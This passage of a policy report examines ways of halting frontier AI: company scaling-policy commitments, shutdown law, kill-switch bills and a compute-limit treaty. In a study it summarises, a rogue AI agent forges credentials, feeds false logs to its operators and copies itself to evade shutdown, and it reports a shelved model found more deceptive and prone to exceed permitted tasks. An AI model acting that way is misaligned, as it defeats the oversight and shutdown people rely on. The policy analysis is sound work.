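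Williams and Freund, who already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, came to support dropping the promise to do so after comparing the company's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant falling behind and losing influence over safety. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it will not follow in practice.

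Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told them, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that they should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

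I would not read GovAI's defence as a defence of company promises in general.

It is good advice for a company given the options it had in February 2026. Accepting it also means conceding much of the critics' case, because a promise the company would have broken under competitive pressure was never an enforceable fallback.

Williams and Freund also argue from Anthropic's own reasoning that if only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, and existing regulation is too weak, then the company ought to push harder for stronger rules. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund acknowledge that the political climate was difficult, but think Anthropic did less than its reasoning called for.

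In June 2026, Anthropic called for developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). In November, its chief executive outlined a federal law with compulsory risk assessments and limits on the speed of self-improvement (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the decision to the company's own leaders.

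### A threshold that Anthropic has now met

The policy's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic intends it to catch the onset of dramatic self-improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

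Zinner's account of the months before shows how hard it is for a developer to recognise when it has reached its own trigger. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. When the measured value is that close to the threshold, a company may honestly doubt that it has crossed it, but it may also be engaging in wishful thinking.

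Timing is a separate difficulty. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it amended the warning to admit that this had already occurred. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is over. Anthropic's decision to count expected progress partly solves this, but outsiders cannot check it well because the company has withheld some of its forecasts from the public.

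At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI search them for dangerous behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and reports open to outside review, but none of these measures halts development. The finding could make the first promise in Appendix A apply, but only if Anthropic expects a highly capable model imminently and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

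### Stops that companies have made

Other leading developers have written halt clauses with similar gaps. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt at "critical" capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was looser. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put deployment or development on hold or take additional measures such as more precise testing. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

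A developer can stop itself, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, who said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market because of its own tests, which is evidence against the view that developers will always release whatever they have built.

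But by then OpenAI had already trained the model. Shelving it kept it from customers but did not delete the weights or idle the chips, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A release decision also comes too late to prevent accidents inside the company, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which took place during internal tests.

Two other decisions provide better evidence about training. One was OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, and the other was a training delay at Anthropic, which Amodei disclosed on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put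 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI.

Companies do stop when their own leaders judge it worthwhile, sometimes to their own disadvantage, so the claim that they never stop is false. But nothing obliges competitors to stop too. These stops have also been short or partial, so they are little evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year while others moved ahead.

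State and European laws have so far added little that could stop a developer. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act draw on the companies' own frameworks, and Anthropic says they are starting to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate compliance document. A legal duty to publish a plan makes it easier to see when a developer ought to stop, but it does not give officials the power to stop it.

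### Whether the government could cut the power

People often cite cutting the power as the last resort. President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop" dangerous AI systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, is the most detailed check on that assumption. It concludes that if the US government decided tomorrow to cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

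The study places cutting the power last among six responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that no person knows about |
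| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

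Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations, using rented space in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build, but gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

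In this case the early responses fail for ordinary reasons, such as a licence that left the developer without a shutdown control. More generally, Colgan and colleagues write, a developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act. The system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so their probabilities should not be multiplied as if they were independent.

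Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail. Officials may have trouble finding where the agent is physically running. Even if they find it, disconnecting the data centre from the grid is at best a weak backstop, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The study also finds that it is legally and institutionally unclear who could enforce an order. If private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and a court order takes time.

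According to Colgan and colleagues, current policy proposals do not fix this because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and largely neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Even if a law named an official to give the order, somebody would still need to know which building to go to and how to turn off its generators.

The position may be better than the finding suggests, because the study considered only a serious but limited threat and US domestic authority. Colgan and colleagues accept that in a civilisational emergency people might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles. The position may also be worse, because they assume an agent that cannot quickly move elsewhere, and they warn that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device. If a system can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting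 the power to one building probably won't work.

### The House kill-switch bill

Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which attracted attention in July 2026. Its supporters argue that AI systems can go rogue and behave dangerously, so companies need a way to shut them down. According to the German broadcaster DW, an affected company would disable or slow down technical processes until the rogue agent stopped, rather than use a physical switch.

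That corresponds to the early, company-controlled responses in the Brown study. Starting there is sensible because a developer can usually act faster and more precisely than a utility. The bill would help most where a company can stop its system but has not prepared to. It would help much less in the study's own scenario, where the developer has no control over the agent and the firm running it sees falsified logs. By late October the bill had not given officials a quick alternative either, since Colgan and colleagues still found no lawful way to cut the power fast enough.

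*AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, supports both the kill switch and rules on reporting incidents. Under one proposal, a federal department would receive reports within seven days and have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious cases. Such reporting could address a weakness that the July attack exposed, because officials cannot order a shutdown of something they have not heard about, although seven days is a long time to wait if an agent is spreading.

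Opponents think the switch itself is dangerous. The most extreme form of this view is the title of a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. A more modest version is hard to dismiss. A built-in way to shut down a widely used system is also a target for hackers and hostile governments, and hospitals or utilities that depend on the system would suffer if someone triggered it. Colgan and colleagues raise the related worry that a rogue system might compromise the computers that would carry a shutdown order.

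Companies are building shutdown tools without waiting for the law. Axios reports that they could turn off individual servers, but that powerful systems run across many machines and have no single off switch. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An AI monitor would check the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Automation could remove the days of delay that made the July attack possible, but Pachocki says OpenAI can rely less and less on the written reasoning that the monitor would check.

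### Stopping a system and stopping development

Even a perfect kill switch would only shut down one system that had already gone wrong. The developer would keep its researchers, its chips and probably a copy of the weights, and could start training a successor the next day. The critics want an enforceable fallback that works earlier and can stop a company that still controls its models and wants to continue.

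Some of the practical difficulties are smaller when the target is a developer rather than an escaped system. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it. A company also has an address and executives whom a court can summon. Backup generators are less of an obstacle to cutting the power, because keeping a site going through an outage is much easier than powering a months-long training run, although a data centre with its own power plant could hold out.

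The legal difficulty may be greater. With a rogue agent, officials can point to victims and ask a judge for an urgent order. A company training a more capable model may have harmed nobody and broken no law, so officials would need authority to act on risk alone. None of the measures described above clearly gives them that authority. The bills in Congress to ban superintelligence would go much further than the kill-switch bill, but they are not law.

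Governments may still have more influence over individual models than this suggests. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, the blogger Vonk (2026) refers to the US government "pulling" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If that is accurate, a government has stopped the use of a leading developer's model. Anthropic evidently continued developing the line, since Vonk was writing with the help of Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

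In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic accepted that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

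## How a compute-based halt would work

The model treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 would give governments the power to stop a developer that wants to continue. Under its fifteen articles, a coalition led by the United States and China would block progress towards superintelligence by limiting how much compute anyone may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

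### The rules of the draft agreement

The central rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025, took four or five times as much compute, so the ban would stop every leading developer from training a new flagship model from scratch.

The limit for post-training older models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The treaty could not realistically stop people from running those models, but it could stop large improvements to them.

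Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. The developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the treaty. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then both approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list, to keep out methods that researchers discover after the treaty begins. If a run shows worrying capabilities, the agency can order a pause.

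This middle band starts at 10^22 FLOP, and runs below that need no approval. If cost rises in proportion to compute, MIRI's estimate implies that a run at the bottom of the band costs about $10,000, which an ordinary university laboratory could afford. The agency could exempt safe kinds of work, and would probably need to do so often.

The treaty enforces these limits mainly by controlling the chips. Any set of linked or co-located AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could keep operating where they are, under monitoring, but owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely.

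Governments would have 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, using compulsory reporting, sales records, electricity data and inspections. Under the timetable in an appendix to the draft, authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have about two years, rather than 120 days, to find the rest. These smaller clusters hold only a small share of the world's AI compute, because most chips are in relatively few large sites.

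Monitors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but the agency would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. Transfers of chip-making equipment would face stricter rules, even between members, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can keep producing more. The US and China could also cap yearly production so no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

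Inspectors then have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could run models but not train large ones. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off.

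Limits on compute would soon lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less compute, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Some of this work would continue under supervision, but the rest would be illegal, and members could not fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the compute limits meaningful.

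They think the restrictions are enforceable partly because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and protect whistleblowers, which would be fairly easy with so few specialists. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Policing everyone who might have a good idea would be far more intrusive and much less reliable.

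A member that suspects a breach can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the two countries that govern the treaty find a breach, they can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may use cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes on hardware to disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence.

### What would stay legal

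The most important permitted activity is running existing models. A company could keep selling access to the chatbots and coding agents it had already trained, to any number of customers. People could also try new ways of prompting those models, because prompting does not change the weights.

The draft encourages AI built for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. The agency could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for such work if it judged them safe. Ordinary computing would be largely unaffected, although intelligence agencies and armed forces with large clusters would have to accept some form of verification.

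A company could run its existing models only under verification. In the early years, it would probably have to allow inspectors on site or switch off its chips, so if it refused access it would lose its current products as well as its next one. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to cooperate.

Allowing inference was also easier to justify when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, because they judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run. That judgment looks weaker since Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If existing models can do a large share of the work that the treaty forbids to human researchers, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, as well as whether the chips were training or running them. Scher and colleagues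 say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

### What sixteen chips can do

The 16-chip limit is meant to make a forbidden training run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In training, chips lose much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic but optimistic assumption is that they achieve half of that rate:

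16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At this speed, the cluster passes 10^22 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. It needs a hundred times as long, or about four years, to pass 10^24.

The treaty defines an H100 as performing 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a 16-bit number format, so the round figure of 10^15 is only about 1% too high. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip works twice as fast. Both calculations are correct. The shorter times apply to any developer who trains in FP8, because the treaty counts every operation regardless of precision.

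The cluster limit therefore does much more to enforce the outright ban than to enforce the approval threshold. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could exceed the approval threshold in one or two weeks, with only the law to stop them. Exceeding the limit set by the ban would take two to four years of continuous running, by which time the chips would be ageing and someone might well have noticed.

The table extends the FP16 calculation to larger clusters and to the higher limits in some other plans.

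| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | 6 years | 600 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks | 8 months | 60 years |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is very hard to enforce, because an undeclared cluster of 100 H100s could exceed it within a year, and one of 1,000 within a month. MIRI itself says that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

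### Why other plans set higher limits

Other advocates of a halt would allow much larger training runs. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that governments should prohibit some AI development, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines controls built into chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal limits on production and export. Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI is a co-author.

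*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds and enforcement measures in eight proposals, four of which include numbers. The approximate H100 figures in the last column were converted from operations per second.

| Plan | Training banned above | Approval, licence or registration above | Clusters overseen above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
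| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not given | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The second row lists 10^25 as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example, from regulatory proposals, of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. They want an expert panel to revise whatever limit governments choose.

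The compute limits in the strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because the plans use the bans for different purposes. MIRI wants to keep new models below the existing frontier because nobody knows how far beyond it the danger begins. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The loosest limit, 10^27 FLOP, is about twice the size of that training run, so in 2025 it would have left developers room to build somewhat larger models. Newer runs of unpublished size may already have exceeded it.

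Below their caps, the looser plans rely on regulators. In a brief for American lawmakers, ControlAI proposes requiring developers to get a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre would grade systems by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. If a system was strong in all three, its developer would need a regulator to approve its safety plan before training, and would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before release. That works only if regulators can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. MIRI doubts that anyone can do this yet for very capable systems, so it relies on a cruder limit that doesn't require that judgment.

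The proposals also limit different things. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count the compute that went into a model's training data as well as the compute used to train the model itself. If a small model learned from the outputs of a large one, the large model's total would count toward the small model's. The MIRI draft applies its limits to each training run, so the same small model could be under 10^24 FLOP by the draft's count and far above it by Aguirre's. Aguirre would also limit how fast a developer may run an AI system, to 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft has no general cap on speed.

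Higher compute limits are easier to enforce. According to the table of training times, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about six years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only about two days to reach 10^24. MIRI says it gave little weight to ease of enforcement. It would rather have a limit that is hard to enforce than an easily enforced one that may be too high to prevent disaster.

MIRI has no calculation showing that 10^24 FLOP is safe. The best-known method of forecasting from compute estimates how well a model will predict text, which is hard to translate into what the model will be able to do, and it assumes that methods and data stay the same. MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. One reader replied that 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 can perform in little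 more than a day. If so, no government could enforce a compute limit. Few people expect the requirement to be that low, but every plan of this kind depends on it being high enough for governments to enforce a limit.

Existing laws provide little guidance on where to set the limit for a ban, because their compute thresholds only determine which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Another reader warned MIRI that politicians might regard its limit as extreme compared with these thresholds, and suspected that lawmakers had chosen the thresholds for political feasibility.

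### Which checks are ready

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the technical readiness of measures that a halt might use. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work before real use, and "low" means it lacks even a functional prototype.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; keeping monitors in them permanently; spotting new chip factories; protecting whistleblowers |
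| Medium | Moving AI chips into declared data centres; inspecting chip factories; making chips that can run models but not train them efficiently; defining and policing forbidden research |
| Low | Chips that report their own location; chips that enforce limits on their use; monitoring through software; automated auditors |

The measures that depend on people and paperwork are mostly available now, but the technology that would replace inspectors mostly is not, which is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first. The grades cover only technology. Stationing Chinese inspectors permanently in a Microsoft data centre would face obvious political obstacles, though no technical ones.

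Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, is more optimistic about controls built into chips. Many phones already refuse unapproved software and become useless to a thief. AI chips with similar features could connect only to approved partners, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing a licence. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a government that owns the chips and can take them apart is harder to resist than the thief a phone usually faces. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable state trying to break them covertly. The estimate was more than a year old when they wrote, and they knew of no significant progress since. They hope engineers could add such controls to existing chips within one or two years of finishing the design, if authorities already knew where the chips were.

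Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three problems: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the first two to remain manageable, because inspectors can have a known data centre's power cut if they are unsure how it is being used, and governments can stop production at the few relevant factories if monitors lose track of new chips.

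The weak point of a compute-based halt is finding undeclared chips. Satellite images can reveal sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, largely because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. In one test, a classifier found every data centre using more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

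Sales records can help investigators find out who owns existing chips. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also account for much of the rest, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. Any untraced chips would weaken trust between the two main parties, especially as Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

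A site too small for satellites to find could still exceed the 10^24 limit in about three weeks, so the MIRI draft relies heavily on sales records, informants and national intelligence agencies. The draft acknowledges that some states or companies may try to evade the rules, and that nobody can predict how often they would succeed.

A group could break the limit and still be unable to build superintelligence. At the rate assumed above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than 30 years to match Grok 4's training compute. This gap between the limit and the frontier gives inspectors some room for error, though algorithmic progress would shrink it. If monitors kept control of new chips, hidden chips could not be replaced as they wore out, so the danger from undeclared hardware should be greatest in the first few years.

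The other plans cover this problem in less detail. Koopmanschap and Barten found that neither Aguirre's plan nor the Pause Button paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, includes measures for detecting hidden chips. *A Narrow Path* includes satellite and aerial surveillance and monitoring of electricity use. A lack of detection measures matters less under a cap of 10^27 FLOP than under one of 10^25, because only a very large hidden site could break the higher cap quickly.

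### Who would start, run and enforce the halt

MIRI's halt would begin when the treaty enters into force, so the difficult decision comes earlier, when governments choose whether to sign. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have built a record of success over several years and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence.

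Aguirre's example would start sooner. The US government would ask companies that operate in the country or use American-made chips to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would build a national system of registration and chip controls within about a year while negotiating with China and other chip-making countries. The request would need no treaty, but it would not be an enforceable fallback by itself.

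Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council and make the main decisions together. Both must agree before the council changes the treaty or adds a member. The head of the technical agency can change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Neither country can loosen the rules alone, which protects the halt from a change of government in either country. Other treaty members can make recommendations but have no vote unless they join the council.

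The need for consensus creates a problem when the United States or China is the suspect. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any country, with access within 24 hours, but the council must approve each one unanimously. As written, this seems to let either country block an inspection on its own territory, and perhaps also a formal finding that it broke the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the information the technical agency collects and expecting each to run its own intelligence effort. A refusal would also make the other side more suspicious. Still, barring a country from voting on inspections of its own sites would make the treaty more credible.

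Physical enforcement is strongest against companies. If a developer ignored the ban, there would be monitors inside its data centre, a treaty would oblige its government to stop it, and the authorities could switch off its chips. This fallback would be enforceable without anyone having to prove that a model had already caused harm.

Enforcement against a major power is much weaker. A country may leave with a year's notice, but must first hand over or disable its covered chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it refuses, the remaining members can use sanctions, sabotage or force. Any member may act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a government might not keep that promise after its data centres were bombed. Between the United States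 and China, compliance would depend mostly on mutual assurance, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. The draft mentions but does not adopt a stronger option, in which each country could permanently disable the other's large clusters.

The halt would cover every developer in every member country, including government projects. It would apply to training, post-training and research, but not to most inference. Countries outside the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips from members and could face the same disruptive measures if they tried to build superintelligence.

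## Why critics want the halt capacity built in advance

A government that finds the MIRI draft too burdensome today could keep it in reserve and sign it only if alignment visibly failed. Critics reply that the agreement might no longer work by then. They think that s, the probability in f(1 − ns) that a stop works once people have noticed the danger, falls the longer governments wait. Chips spread to more owners, better methods get more out of each chip, and nobody can untrain a dangerous model.

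Barnett (2026), who helped write the draft agreement, makes this argument most fully in *The Closing Window*. Barnett asks whether governments that one day want to restrain AI will still be able to.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett sorts fifteen developments into four groups and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
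|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware tracking | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Chip owners learning to fool the monitors |
| Threshold erosion | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference | Training across many small sites; failed research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people | None | None |
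| Political feasibility | None | Dependence on AI; a more divided world | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Governments can collect hardware, at some expense, and can change their minds about inspections, but they can't erase public knowledge of a training method or recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Barnett also maps which developments cause which. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to someone training what Barnett calls a "catastrophically dangerous" model. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

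Barnett counts states' refusal of international inspections as reversible, since a later government can let the inspectors in. But without inspections, restrictions on research may fail, which would make training cheaper and could let somebody train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. A later government couldn't undo that training. The paper's best argument against waiting is probably that a reversible decision can have irreversible results. Barnett gives no probabilities for these steps, though, so the map shows how governments could lose the option to halt but not how likely that is.

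The hardware problems come partly from governments. A state that expects a ban may stockpile chips, and one with chips in military data centres may not want anyone to count them. Smuggling adds chips that aren't in official records. Most computing power is still in a few large sites, but a halt depends on the absolute number of missing chips. A tracking system that missed 1% of the 20 million chips Epoch AI has counted would miss 200,000.

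A halt could become politically harder to agree on over time. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and people who rely on AI for work or companionship will not want governments to hold it back. AI companies, which Barnett expects to lobby against restraint, are growing richer. A war between the United States and China could rule out negotiations.

### Training a model and running it

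Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Barnett therefore treats the training of the first dangerous model as the point at which a halt becomes much harder. From then on, governments have to watch every site that could run the model, instead of just the large sites, and know what each one is doing with it.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody can yet prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also produces many copies, since developers spread the weights over many chips and save checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole process, someone might recover the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour,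 such as its power use. This would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer owns the machines.

If someone trained such a model, Barnett would want authorities at least to monitor the developer's inference and watch for attempts to move the weights. Monitoring might come too late if someone had moved a copy before it began.

The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have about 1.3 terabytes, just enough for the largest open models. An owner could run a leaked model of that size without breaking the limit. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters, which are far more numerous.

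A model that could obtain its own computing power and copy itself would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. These measures might also fail, because some data centres have shielding.

### How better methods erode a compute limit

A compute limit also weakens even if nobody breaks it, because training methods improve. Suppose a model with some capability takes C FLOP to train today, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability takes C/g^t FLOP, so a limit meant to hold capability constant has to fall at the same rate.

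The most cited value of g is 3. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60, which would bring the limit down to about 1.7 × 10^22 after one year. The table applies the formula to several published estimates. The last column keeps the limit at 10^24 and shows how long it would be before a legal training run could match Grok 4, which used about 500 times as much compute.

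| Improvement per year (g) | Limit after 1 year | Limit after 3 years | Time until a 10^24 run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 13 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 5.7 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 10^23 | 10^21 | 2.7 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 years |

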